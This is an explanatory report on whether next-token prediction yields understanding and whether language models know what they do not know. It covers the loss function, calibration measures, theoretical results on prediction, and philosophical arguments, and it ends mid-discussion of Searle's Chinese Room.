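# Next-Token Prediction, Understanding, and Whether Language Models Know What They Do Not Know

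## Next-token prediction, understanding and self-knowledge defined

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea of generating text this way to Claude Shannon in 1948. Today's models are much larger than earlier ones and learn from much more text.

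Researchers disagree about whether training a language model to predict text can produce anything like human understanding, and whether a model can recognise its own ignorance in a way that an outsider could check. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes experts who reach opposite verdicts about the same system, partly because they use words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" differently. The dispute is also partly about facts.

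### Tokens and the cross-entropy loss

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An automatic procedure decides which pieces go into the vocabulary. In one common procedure, byte pair encoding, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. As a result, common words stay whole while rare ones are split into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "beautiful" remains one token but "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den".

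Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and suppose that "Canberra" is a single token. After the first five words, a model might give 0.5 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.2 to all other tokens combined. The training program then computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Here the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the model had given "Canberra" only 0.05, the penalty would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

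The logarithm makes confident misses expensive. A probability of 1 costs nothing, each tenfold drop adds about 2.3, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability nears zero. For a passage of T tokens, the loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power L, and is easier to picture than L itself. A model that always assigns the true token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing at random between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is always 0.05, the perplexity is 20. After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

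Only the probability of the true next token enters this calculation. The penalty in the example is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability went to "Sydney" or to "banana". The target is also whatever the text contains, true or false. On a web page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital, "Sydney" is the correct prediction, and Jurafsky and Martin note that nothing in the algorithm enforces truth. (Over many pages the loss is lowest when probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, which gives pretraining a link to calibration, defined below.)

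During training, the model always continues from the real text, so even if it gave "Sydney" a higher probability, its next prediction follows "Canberra". In use, there is no real text to follow, so each token the model picks becomes part of the passage it continues.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is trained to predict the next token in web pages, books, articles and computer code. One open English collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that comes next in it is the correct answer.

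Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text plausibly but poor at doing what people ask. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may produce the recipe or a second request, since both occur on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. They usually start by training the model to imitate good responses to example instructions, still using the cross-entropy loss. They then use preference training, in which people, or sometimes another model, mark the better of two responses, and the training makes responses like the preferred one more probable.

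Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that must compile. In the version van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to the same problem and the program scores each one, for example +1 for right and −1 for wrong. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored better than the rest. This stage has no human text to match, so an answer that no person ever wrote gets full reward if it passes the check.

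A popular argument is that language models cannot reason or understand because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". They point out that it overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but a description of an eagle that mentioned only reproduction would leave out its eyesight. Rebutting this argument does not show that models understand. The much stronger claim that good enough prediction forces a model to understand needs its own evidence.

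### Four things people mean by "understanding"

Van Duijn and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Such an even split suggests that people may be answering different questions, and at least four are being asked.

One meaning of understanding is competence that transfers to new cases. A pupil who understands long division can divide numbers that were never in the textbook. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is how someone does on a particular occasion. A model may pass a test without the ability because the questions were in its training data, or because some surface pattern happened to go with the right answers. It may also have the ability and still fail, for example because it handles the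 answer format badly. Calling the competence human-like adds a claim about how the ability is acquired and where it fails. People accept an invalid argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, so a flawless logician would be competent but not human-like in this respect. Models are also trained on far more words than any child encounters, so equal scores need not mean similar learning.

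In a second sense, a system understands a domain if it has a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the domain's structure and that the system uses to produce its output. The definition requires use because a system can contain information that doesn't affect anything it does. In the classic example, from the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if they had memorised only a sequence of turns. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model", in which an observer can read the state of the domain from the model's internal activity, from a strong one. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, help cause the output and carry over to new situations. A human-like world model must also work offline, as when people imagine a move before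 making it.

Other writers define understanding in terms of reference. The word "Canberra" refers to a city, and on this view, to understand the word is to stand in the right relation to that city. The relation between words and what they refer to is called grounding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols. People learn many of their words alongside sight, touch and action, and they usually intend to refer to something when they speak. A human-like grasp of words would include some of this experience and intention, but researchers disagree about whether reference itself requires it.

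Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean conscious grasp, the experience of something making sense. Philosophers call a system phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. Access could in principle be present without any experience, but "human-like" understanding in this sense requires the experience. A model's own reports are weak evidence of experience, because its training text is full of people describing their inner lives. The deeper obstacle is disagreement about what consciousness requires. Computational functionalists think the right kind of computation is enough, while biological naturalists tie consciousness to living bodies, so they could agree on every other fact about a language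 model and still disagree about its experience. David Chalmers, who takes the possibility seriously, put the chance that the models of 2023 were conscious at below ten percent.

These kinds of understanding are largely independent, so an experiment that shows one does not establish the others. A satellite navigation program has an accurate map and plans new routes, but hardly anyone would say it consciously grasps anything. Most people can refer to quarks without a usable model of how quarks behave.

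### Why recognising ignorance belongs with understanding

Teachers often test understanding by asking students where they got lost. A student who followed most of a proof can usually point to the line where it stopped making sense. If a student nodded throughout but cannot find the gap, the teacher has reason to doubt that they understood the rest. In everyday judgement, then, understanding something often includes noticing what one does not follow. The connection is closest for competence that transfers, because applying a rule to new cases includes recognizing the cases it does not cover.

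Psychologists have studied the "illusion of knowing", which is overconfidence where knowledge is partial or missing. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, apply the idea to language models. They start from the psychologist John Flavell's view that thinking well about one's own thinking requires an accurate picture of its limits, and expect a model without such a picture to make confident errors however accurate it is overall.

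Understanding and self-knowledge are linked, but loosely enough that each needs its own evidence. A surgeon may understand an operation thoroughly and still overestimate its odds of success, while someone who has never studied Chinese knows that they cannot read it.

### Self-knowledge as monitoring and control

Researchers mostly borrow their ideas of what self-knowledge could mean for a machine from a 1990 account of human memory by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, which divides thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level supervises it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes an exchange in which information about how the task is going flows up to the meta level, which is monitoring, and decisions about whether to continue flow down, which is control. For example, a person asked for the name of a former neighbour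 often has a quick feeling of knowing it or not before any search begins. That feeling is monitoring, and using it to decide whether to search is control.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) stresses that monitoring and control can occur separately. A system may register that an answer is doubtful and give it anyway, which is monitoring without control. It may also exercise control without monitoring by applying a blanket policy, such as adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied the two together in a 1996 experiment, in which participants answered questions and then decided whether to volunteer or withhold each answer. The key measure was how well those decisions tracked accuracy.

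In this report, a model's self-knowledge is its ability to track what it knows and can do, and to act on that. Both parts are necessary because monitoring becomes useful only when it is coupled to control (*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, 2026). The definition makes no claim about experience, and it is stricter than those used in much of the literature. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of metacognition, and many papers that use the term for little more than asking a model to review and revise its output.

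Şenol and colleagues measure control by how often a model declines or hedges on questions chosen to lie beyond its knowledge. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Detecting such a blanket policy requires questions the model can answer, such as those in a separate check the team ran, where a document supplied to the model contained the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination, worked through ten answers

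Outside observers can measure evidence of monitoring by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy, in terms of calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination, which psychologists often call "sensitivity", is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

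Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Both get the first six right and the last four wrong, but they report different levels of confidence.

| Answers | Result | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 50% | 60% |
| 7 to 10 | wrong | 50% | 60% |

Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A has five answers at 90% confidence, all right, for a gap of 0.1. It has another five at 50%, of which one is right, for a gap of 0.3. Its error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Model B has a single group at 60%, and 60% of its answers are right, so its error is zero and it is perfectly calibrated.

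Model B's confidence scores also do not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the share of all pairings of a right answer with a wrong one in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairings. For Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 20 pairings and ties in 4, which gives 22/24, or about 0.92. For Model B, all 24 pairings tie, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

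The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Model A's total is 5 × 0.01 for the first five answers, 0.25 for the sixth and 4 × 0.25 for the wrong ones, which makes 1.30, or 0.13 per answer. Model B's total is 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, or 0.24 per answer, so Model A has the better score even though its calibration is worse.

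Splitting the Brier score into parts shows why. With six answers in ten right, any model that reports 60% for every answer scores 0.24. Model A's miscalibration adds 0.05 to that, and its separation of good answers from bad ones subtracts 0.16, so its score is 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.13. The miscalibration is also easy to correct. Changing every "90%" from model A to "100%" and every "50%" to "20%" would reduce its calibration error on these ten answers to zero and its Brier score to 0.08. No such change can help model B, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

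Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement, and expected calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC reflects both how well a system monitors itself and how well it performs the task. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by a measure of task performance. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues cite, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite order.

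Users see the difference between models A and B once the system is allowed to decline to answer. If answers require more than 80% confidence, model A gives five answers, all correct, and withholds its four mistakes and one correct answer. For model B, any threshold either lets all ten answers through or blocks them all.

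## What predicting text teaches a model and where the training falls short

### The detective novel and the compression argument

The best-known argument that good prediction requires understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was its chief scientist at the time. In a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Grammar is enough to predict that some name comes next, but a model has to understand the clues to give the right one a high probability. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

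His general point was that text is "a projection of the world". People write what they write because of what they know, want and see, so a model that captures the regularities in their text ends up representing some of what lies behind it. He made the same case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year. As early evidence he cited a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. He also pointed out that models trained only on text can report that red is closer to orange than to blue. (Whether words learned this way refer to colours at all is a question about grounding.)

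Sutskever often put the argument in terms of compression, which has an exact link to prediction. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit a passage in as few bits as possible. In arithmetic coding, the sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. The sender keeps only the part that belongs to the actual next token, divides that part in the same way for the token after it, and so on. At the end, the sender transmits a binary number that identifies the remaining interval. The receiver's model produces the same divisions, so the receiver can recover the tokens from the number.

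A likely token shrinks the interval only a little, and a wide interval can be identified with a short number. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, encoding the token takes one bit. At 0.05, it takes about 4.3 bits. These are the earlier cross-entropy penalties, 0.69 and 3.00, converted from nats to bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, therefore describe ordinary language-model training as training for maximum compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) adds that, in practice, such a compressor's performance depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

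Delétang and colleagues also tested this. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures exclude the model itself, which the receiver also needs to decompress the data. Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, but its weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the total was about fourteen times the size of the original.

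The text used in pretraining, by contrast, is far larger than those weights. At roughly four bytes per token, the three trillion tokens of Dolma would fill about 12 terabytes, more than 800 times as much. A model of that size can memorise some passages but not all of them, so it can reach a low loss only by exploiting regularities. The most compact regularity is often the rule that generated the data. For example, a program that adds takes far less space than a list of a million correct sums.

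### Perfect predictors and finite ones

A perfect predictor would give each token its true probability given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the true probability of the whole passage, so the predictor would match its source on anything from single words to whole novels. Near the end of a detective story, no reader could make better use of the clues to predict the culprit's name.

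Even so, perfect prediction would not show how the predictor worked. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each exchange in a giant table of all possible ones. An unlimited table could predict perfectly without containing a model of anything. No real machine could store it, which is why the compression argument depends on the predictor being finite. But a finite predictor's limits can also keep it from learning what produced the text, or from using what it learns.

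Predicting text is sometimes harder than writing it. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for large enough numbers. The predictor could therefore know exactly how the writer made the line and still be unable to finish it. A mystery novelist has a similar advantage over a predictor, because the novelist already knows who the culprit is.

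Solving the hard part of a task may also lower the loss very little. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that has not followed the clues and spreads its probability evenly over the suspects has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on the culprit's name. A model that has solved the case has a loss close to zero there. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is 0.000023 per token. Training will strongly favor solving mysteries only if the same skill lowers the loss in many other places. Keeping track of what each character wants probably does, but checking alibis against train timetables may not.

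A predictor with limited computing power can learn things that an unlimited one would have no use for. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. With unlimited computing power, a predictor could apply the rules. A limited one does better to learn about the objects that emerge and how they interact. These objects include "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid but aren't part of the rules. Finzi and colleagues call the structure that a limited observer can extract from data "epiplexity", and distinguish it from the part that looks random to that observer. A file of random passwords, for example, has plenty of randomness but almost no structure to learn.

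This answers the objection that a model trained on text can contain only what the writers put there. It does not show that the structure a model extracts will transfer to new tasks, and Finzi and colleagues state explicitly that epiplexity does not guarantee this.

Sutskever himself came to stress this gap. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the gap calls for a different kind of system, one that predicts abstract states of the world instead of tokens. In a debate that The Decoder reported, he estimated that a large model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years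 to read, while children learn intuitive physics within months, mostly by looking. These numbers are evidence against calling a model's learning human-like, but a model that learns slowly and wastefully can still become competent.

### What Cao and Vempala proved

Cao and Vempala proved in December 2025 that, under certain conditions, training a model to predict one token at a time produces text that is coherent over a paragraph.

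Their theorem is about tests that try to tell a model's text from real text. Each test reads the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs 1 or 0. It might output 1 if the k tokens contain a grammatical error, for instance, or a wrong step in a calculation. In some trials the k tokens are the document's own, and in others the model wrote them. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two cases, averaged over positions in real documents:

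advantage = P(test outputs 1 on the model's k tokens) − P(test outputs 1 on the real k tokens)

If a test flags 2% of real continuations and 12% of the model's, its advantage is 0.10. The theorem covers all tests that a neural network of limited size and running time can carry out. For any tolerance ε, minimising the next-token loss at a suitable model size produces a model for which every such test has an advantage of at most ε. The required model size grows only polynomially with k, with the size of the tests and with 1/ε, and does not depend on document length.

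The proof supposes that some test has advantage α against a model. The model can then be improved by multiplying the probability of every continuation that the test flags by e^(−α) and rescaling the rest. Cao and Vempala show that this reduces the next-token loss by at least α²/4k, and that a moderately larger network can carry out the improved version. So if moving to the next size up lowers the best achievable loss by less than ε²/4k, no test can have an advantage above ε. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 0.00025. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so drops as large as the threshold can happen only a limited number of times. If developers pick a starting size at random from a large enough range, two sizes are enough with probability at least 0.9, even if the developers don't know what the tests are.

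Any regular fault that shows up over k tokens also raises the one-token loss, so a model that has minimised the loss has removed the fault. One-token training can therefore capture more than local patterns. In Cao and Vempala's example, the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network can check. A model that satisfies the theorem would also write correct derivations, up to the tolerance.

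The conditions are demanding:

- The proof is for recurrent networks, which carry a running memory from token to token. Most current models are transformers, which work differently.
- The training has to find the lowest loss that a network of the given size can reach. In practice, developers adjust weights step by step with no guarantee of getting there. The theorem also leaves open how much text the training would need.
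- The network in the proof may be small but extremely slow, because it runs through every possible continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 10, there are about 10^47 of them. Cao and Vempala think that some such cost is unavoidable for hard cases like factoring.
- Each trial starts from a real document. The guarantee covers mistakes that build up within the k tokens but not what happens after the model has written pages of its own.

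Even where all this holds, passing every test would not settle whether the model understands. The standard is similarity to the training text, so if that text repeats a common misconception, a model that passes will repeat it equally often. A small average advantage also means the model can still fail completely in rare places, such as the one token in a mystery novel that names the murderer. The tests compare the model's output with new documents from the same source, so they don't show whether its competence transfers to unfamiliar problems. And because they examine only the output, they cannot establish whether a world model produced it, let alone whether any experience did.

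### How features useless for the next token arise

Researchers have found that models trained to predict the next token also learn many features that do not help predict it, contrary to a common intuition. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain where these features come from in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if an ideal predictor could predict the next token there without it.

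A transformer performs a calculation at every position in the text, and attention lets calculations at later positions use the results from earlier ones. When the model predicts a later token badly, training also adjusts the earlier calculations that fed into that prediction. So training can build a feature at one position because it will help many tokens later, which Rofin and colleagues call pre-caching. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that training built because it helps in some places runs everywhere, even where it is of no use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and show that these two routes, together with direct learning from the next token, account for the entire training signal.

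In one experiment, Rofin and colleagues used sequences whose first half was random and whose second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the letter A in the first half. To do well in the second half, a model must have registered, at each position in the first half, whether the previous token was an A. That information doesn't help predict the first half, where the next token is random, but ordinary models represented it well. When the researchers blocked corrections from flowing back to earlier positions and gave the two halves separate weights, probes recovered the information much less reliably. Without the backward flow, the models could not learn the task.

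A model trained on the board game Othello showed the same pattern. Its representations were better for squares that affected the next legal move, but it also represented the other squares, for which the training signal came through the two indirect routes.

Small models trained on children's stories also needed pre-caching. Blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, or perplexity from about 13 to 27. The models still handled parts of speech and sentence structure almost as well, so pre-caching seems to matter for something beyond simple syntax. In Gemma 2, a Google language model, features with an unusually large effect on later tokens tended to involve code and other formal material. The team could examine only the finished network, because retraining a model of that size to trace each feature's history would have cost too much.

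One of Rofin and colleagues' results counts against calling this planning. The features that contributed most through pre-caching were not the most useful ones for reading upcoming tokens from Gemma's internal activity. They take this as evidence that a model can anticipate later words mostly because whatever helps predict the next token often helps predict the following ones too.

### The compounding-error argument

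LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors doom any system that writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability ε of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. If the mistakes are independent and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.99^100, or about 37%. For n = 1,000, it gives about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000. A lower error rate slows the decline, but for any fixed rate above zero, the result still approaches zero as n grows.

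The algebra is right, but the assumptions fit language poorly. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that some tokens are more prone to error than others. They cite a measurement that found only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended much on distant context. Most others, such as the second half of a common phrase, are close to certain. Arbuzov and colleagues propose counting only the k "key" tokens, where a mistake would matter. The table below shows the effect if each key token has a 1% error rate and the rest are always correct.

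| Tokens that can go wrong | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 9% of them | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Nine, at any length | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The middle row shows that even when key tokens are few, the decline is still exponential, only slower, if their number grows in proportion to the length. The reply therefore succeeds only if key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues think they do, since even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of choices, but they present this as a hypothesis and have not fitted their curves to any data.

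Recovery from errors makes a larger difference. Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each token but, once off course, recovers with probability 0.1 at each token. The probability that it is on course then levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text gets. Models do revise themselves in the middle of an answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the worry that errors compound, but it has to assume that later tokens never undo an earlier error in its measure of quality.

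If errors are not independent, earlier ones can also make later ones more likely. For example, a model that has made a wrong claim may go on to write a fluent defence of it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which every earlier error adds to the risk of later ones. The failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is the rate at the first step and c is how strongly earlier errors raise the risk. With q and c both at 0.01, the failure rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. The formula expresses an intuition, and nobody has yet fitted it to data.

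The compounding argument therefore cannot establish a limit for language models in general. It does show that long answers depend on catching mistakes, which requires both monitoring and control. A model that misses its errors will behave much more like the first row of the table.

### The path-finding failure

Compounding happens when a model writes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan identified a separate problem in how a model learns. During training, a model always continues from the real text, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task that is easy to solve but very hard to learn through teacher forcing.

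The task is to find a path through a small network of numbered points. Several arms lead out from a starting point and never meet again. Take two arms that both start at 4:

- 4 → 9 → 2 → 15 → 7
- 4 → 11 → 6 → 3 → 8

The model receives the individual connections in scrambled order, along with the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It should answer "4, 9, 2, 15, 7". The simple way to solve this is to begin at the goal and work backwards, since only one connection leads into each point. Training goes wrong as follows:

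1. To predict "2", the model receives the correct answer so far, "4, 9". It only has to find the connection that leaves 9 and copy the point at its other end. The same trick works for 15 and 7.
2. The trick fails for "9", because connections lead from 4 to both 9 and 11. Only the route back from the goal settles which one is right.
3. Copying is easy to learn, so the loss on the last three points soon falls to almost nothing and they stop providing any training signal. The model would have to learn the whole backward search from the first choice alone, where a search that goes only part of the way does no better than a guess.
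4. In use, the model has no correct answer to lean on. It picks 9 or 11 at random and then follows that arm flawlessly to the end. Half the time it arrives at 8.

Bachmann and Nagarajan named the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The problem barely shows in the training loss. The first choice adds a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the other three points add nearly zero, so the average is about 0.17, for a perplexity of only 1.2. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that three models, including a pretrained GPT-2, did no better than chance even with two arms of five points each. Compounding errors cannot explain this, because the models fail at the first decision and make no mistakes afterwards.

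To check their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the shortcut by training models to produce the full path without receiving any of the correct answer along the way. The method did not work consistently, but some models learned the task, which supports the diagnosis that the easy tokens had absorbed the training signal needed to learn the first choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) later described the same sequence, in which the model learns the shortcut and then never learns the first choice.

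This does not contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, because these models have not minimised the loss. They fail the test "Does the path end at the goal?" half the time, and it is exactly the kind of simple test that the theorem covers. A network that searched backwards would remove the remaining loss of 0.69, but the training never finds one. The models also differ from the recurrent networks in the proof. Together, the two results suggest that the weak point lies less in the objective than in whether step-by-step training can find a solution that the objective favours.

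Rofin and colleagues list several later methods that address the problem. One is training a model to predict several coming tokens at once, which removes some of the supplied answers that made copying possible. Others change the objective or the order of the tokens. Reinforcement learning also avoids the original shortcut, because the model has to continue from its own choices and a program scores the finished path. A reward alone might not teach the backward search if the model shows no sign of it to begin with. But a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can trace the route from the goal one easy step at a time. The 2024 result is best read as a clear example of a model lacking an ability despite its low loss. It doesn't establish a limit on models trained in other ways.

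### What a training objective can settle

The redescription fallacy is the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "only predicts tokens". The path-finding task helps to show what is wrong with it. Knowing the training objective led Bachmann and Nagarajan to predict a particular failure, and they then trained models to test the prediction. Someone who commits the fallacy skips that test. Millière and Buckner accept that facts about an untrained model can settle some questions, and give mathematical limits on what a transformer can compute as an example. Such facts usually can't settle whether a trained model reasons.

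A better argument for sceptics is that models do well on problems close to their training examples and poorly on others, and that merely rewording a problem can make them fail. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what trained models do.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the fallacy confuses different levels of explanation. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, partly by giving them brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the errors. This learning produces ordinary thought. Someone doing a sum, for example, carries the one without thinking about having children or about the next sensation. Alexander sees the same levels in AI, where companies take the place of evolution and next-token prediction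 takes the place of sensory prediction.

He supports this with research from Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model counts the characters in a line using helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and it rotates these curves to compare the count with the line's length. This is literally next-token prediction, but the description "it predicts the next token" reveals nothing about the mechanism.

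Alexander concedes that the popular comparison with evolution is slightly off, because it matches evolution, the outer process, with token prediction, the inner one. Token prediction is better compared to predictive coding, a match he calls close but not exact. Another difference is that a child can push a cup off the table and watch what happens, while a model in pretraining cannot affect the text it learns from. Predictive coding is also a theory about the brain that could be wrong or incomplete.

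None of this justifies the fallacy, but the analogy isn't evidence that models think well, either. Two learners can both improve by prediction and develop very different abilities, depending on what they predict and how much they learn from each example. Alexander agrees that such differences could matter. Researchers still have to test a given model and examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned.

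### Whether reinforcement learning leaves a next-token predictor

Models trained with reinforcement learning still write one token at a time, but McGoldrick (2026) argues in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* that the name no longer fits them, because they have learned from their own successful attempts as well as existing text.

McGoldrick uses an analogy of two chess programs. One was trained on grandmaster games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The other has searched every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a predictor of moves, since it isn't estimating what anyone will play.

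The analogy is simplified, because reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model, which is more like letting the grandmaster imitator practise. Much of what the model draws on still comes from pretraining. But the distinction between imitation and practice matters for how good a model can get. Sutskever argued in 2023 that a model trained only to imitate people could surpass them, because a good enough predictor could work out what an imaginary person of much greater ability would write. That relies on extrapolating well beyond the training text. Practice against a reliable check is a more direct route, because a correct answer is rewarded whether or not any person could have produced it.

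Training a model on more than prediction does not by itself give it understanding, if understanding means competence that transfers to new tasks. In his 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, partly because companies design their reinforcement learning with the published tests in mind.

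Reinforcement learning also changes what a model's probabilities mean. When a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, it is estimating how often such a text continues with that word. After training on rewards, the same 0.5 is only the chance that the model will choose the word, and rewarding correct final answers does not require that chance to match how often the word is right.

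## Whether words learned only from text can have meaning

A model may learn from text alone how red relates to other colours without its word "red" being about any colour. This is the grounding problem, which Harnad illustrated with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by rule, whereas a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with those. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that using vectors does not by itself solve the problem, because a system's vectors may relate only to one another, just as symbols may.

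One question is whether a model's words have intrinsic meaning, meaning that does not depend on someone interpreting them. A photocopied letter is an easy case because the person who wrote the letter meant something by it. But a language model mostly writes sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no author to supply the meaning.

The sceptical case draws heavily on two thought experiments published forty years apart. People often cite them together, although they rule out different things.

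### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program can answer "no", although the story does not say so, because it contains general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this position "strong AI" and argued against it.

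Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in four steps:

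1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough.

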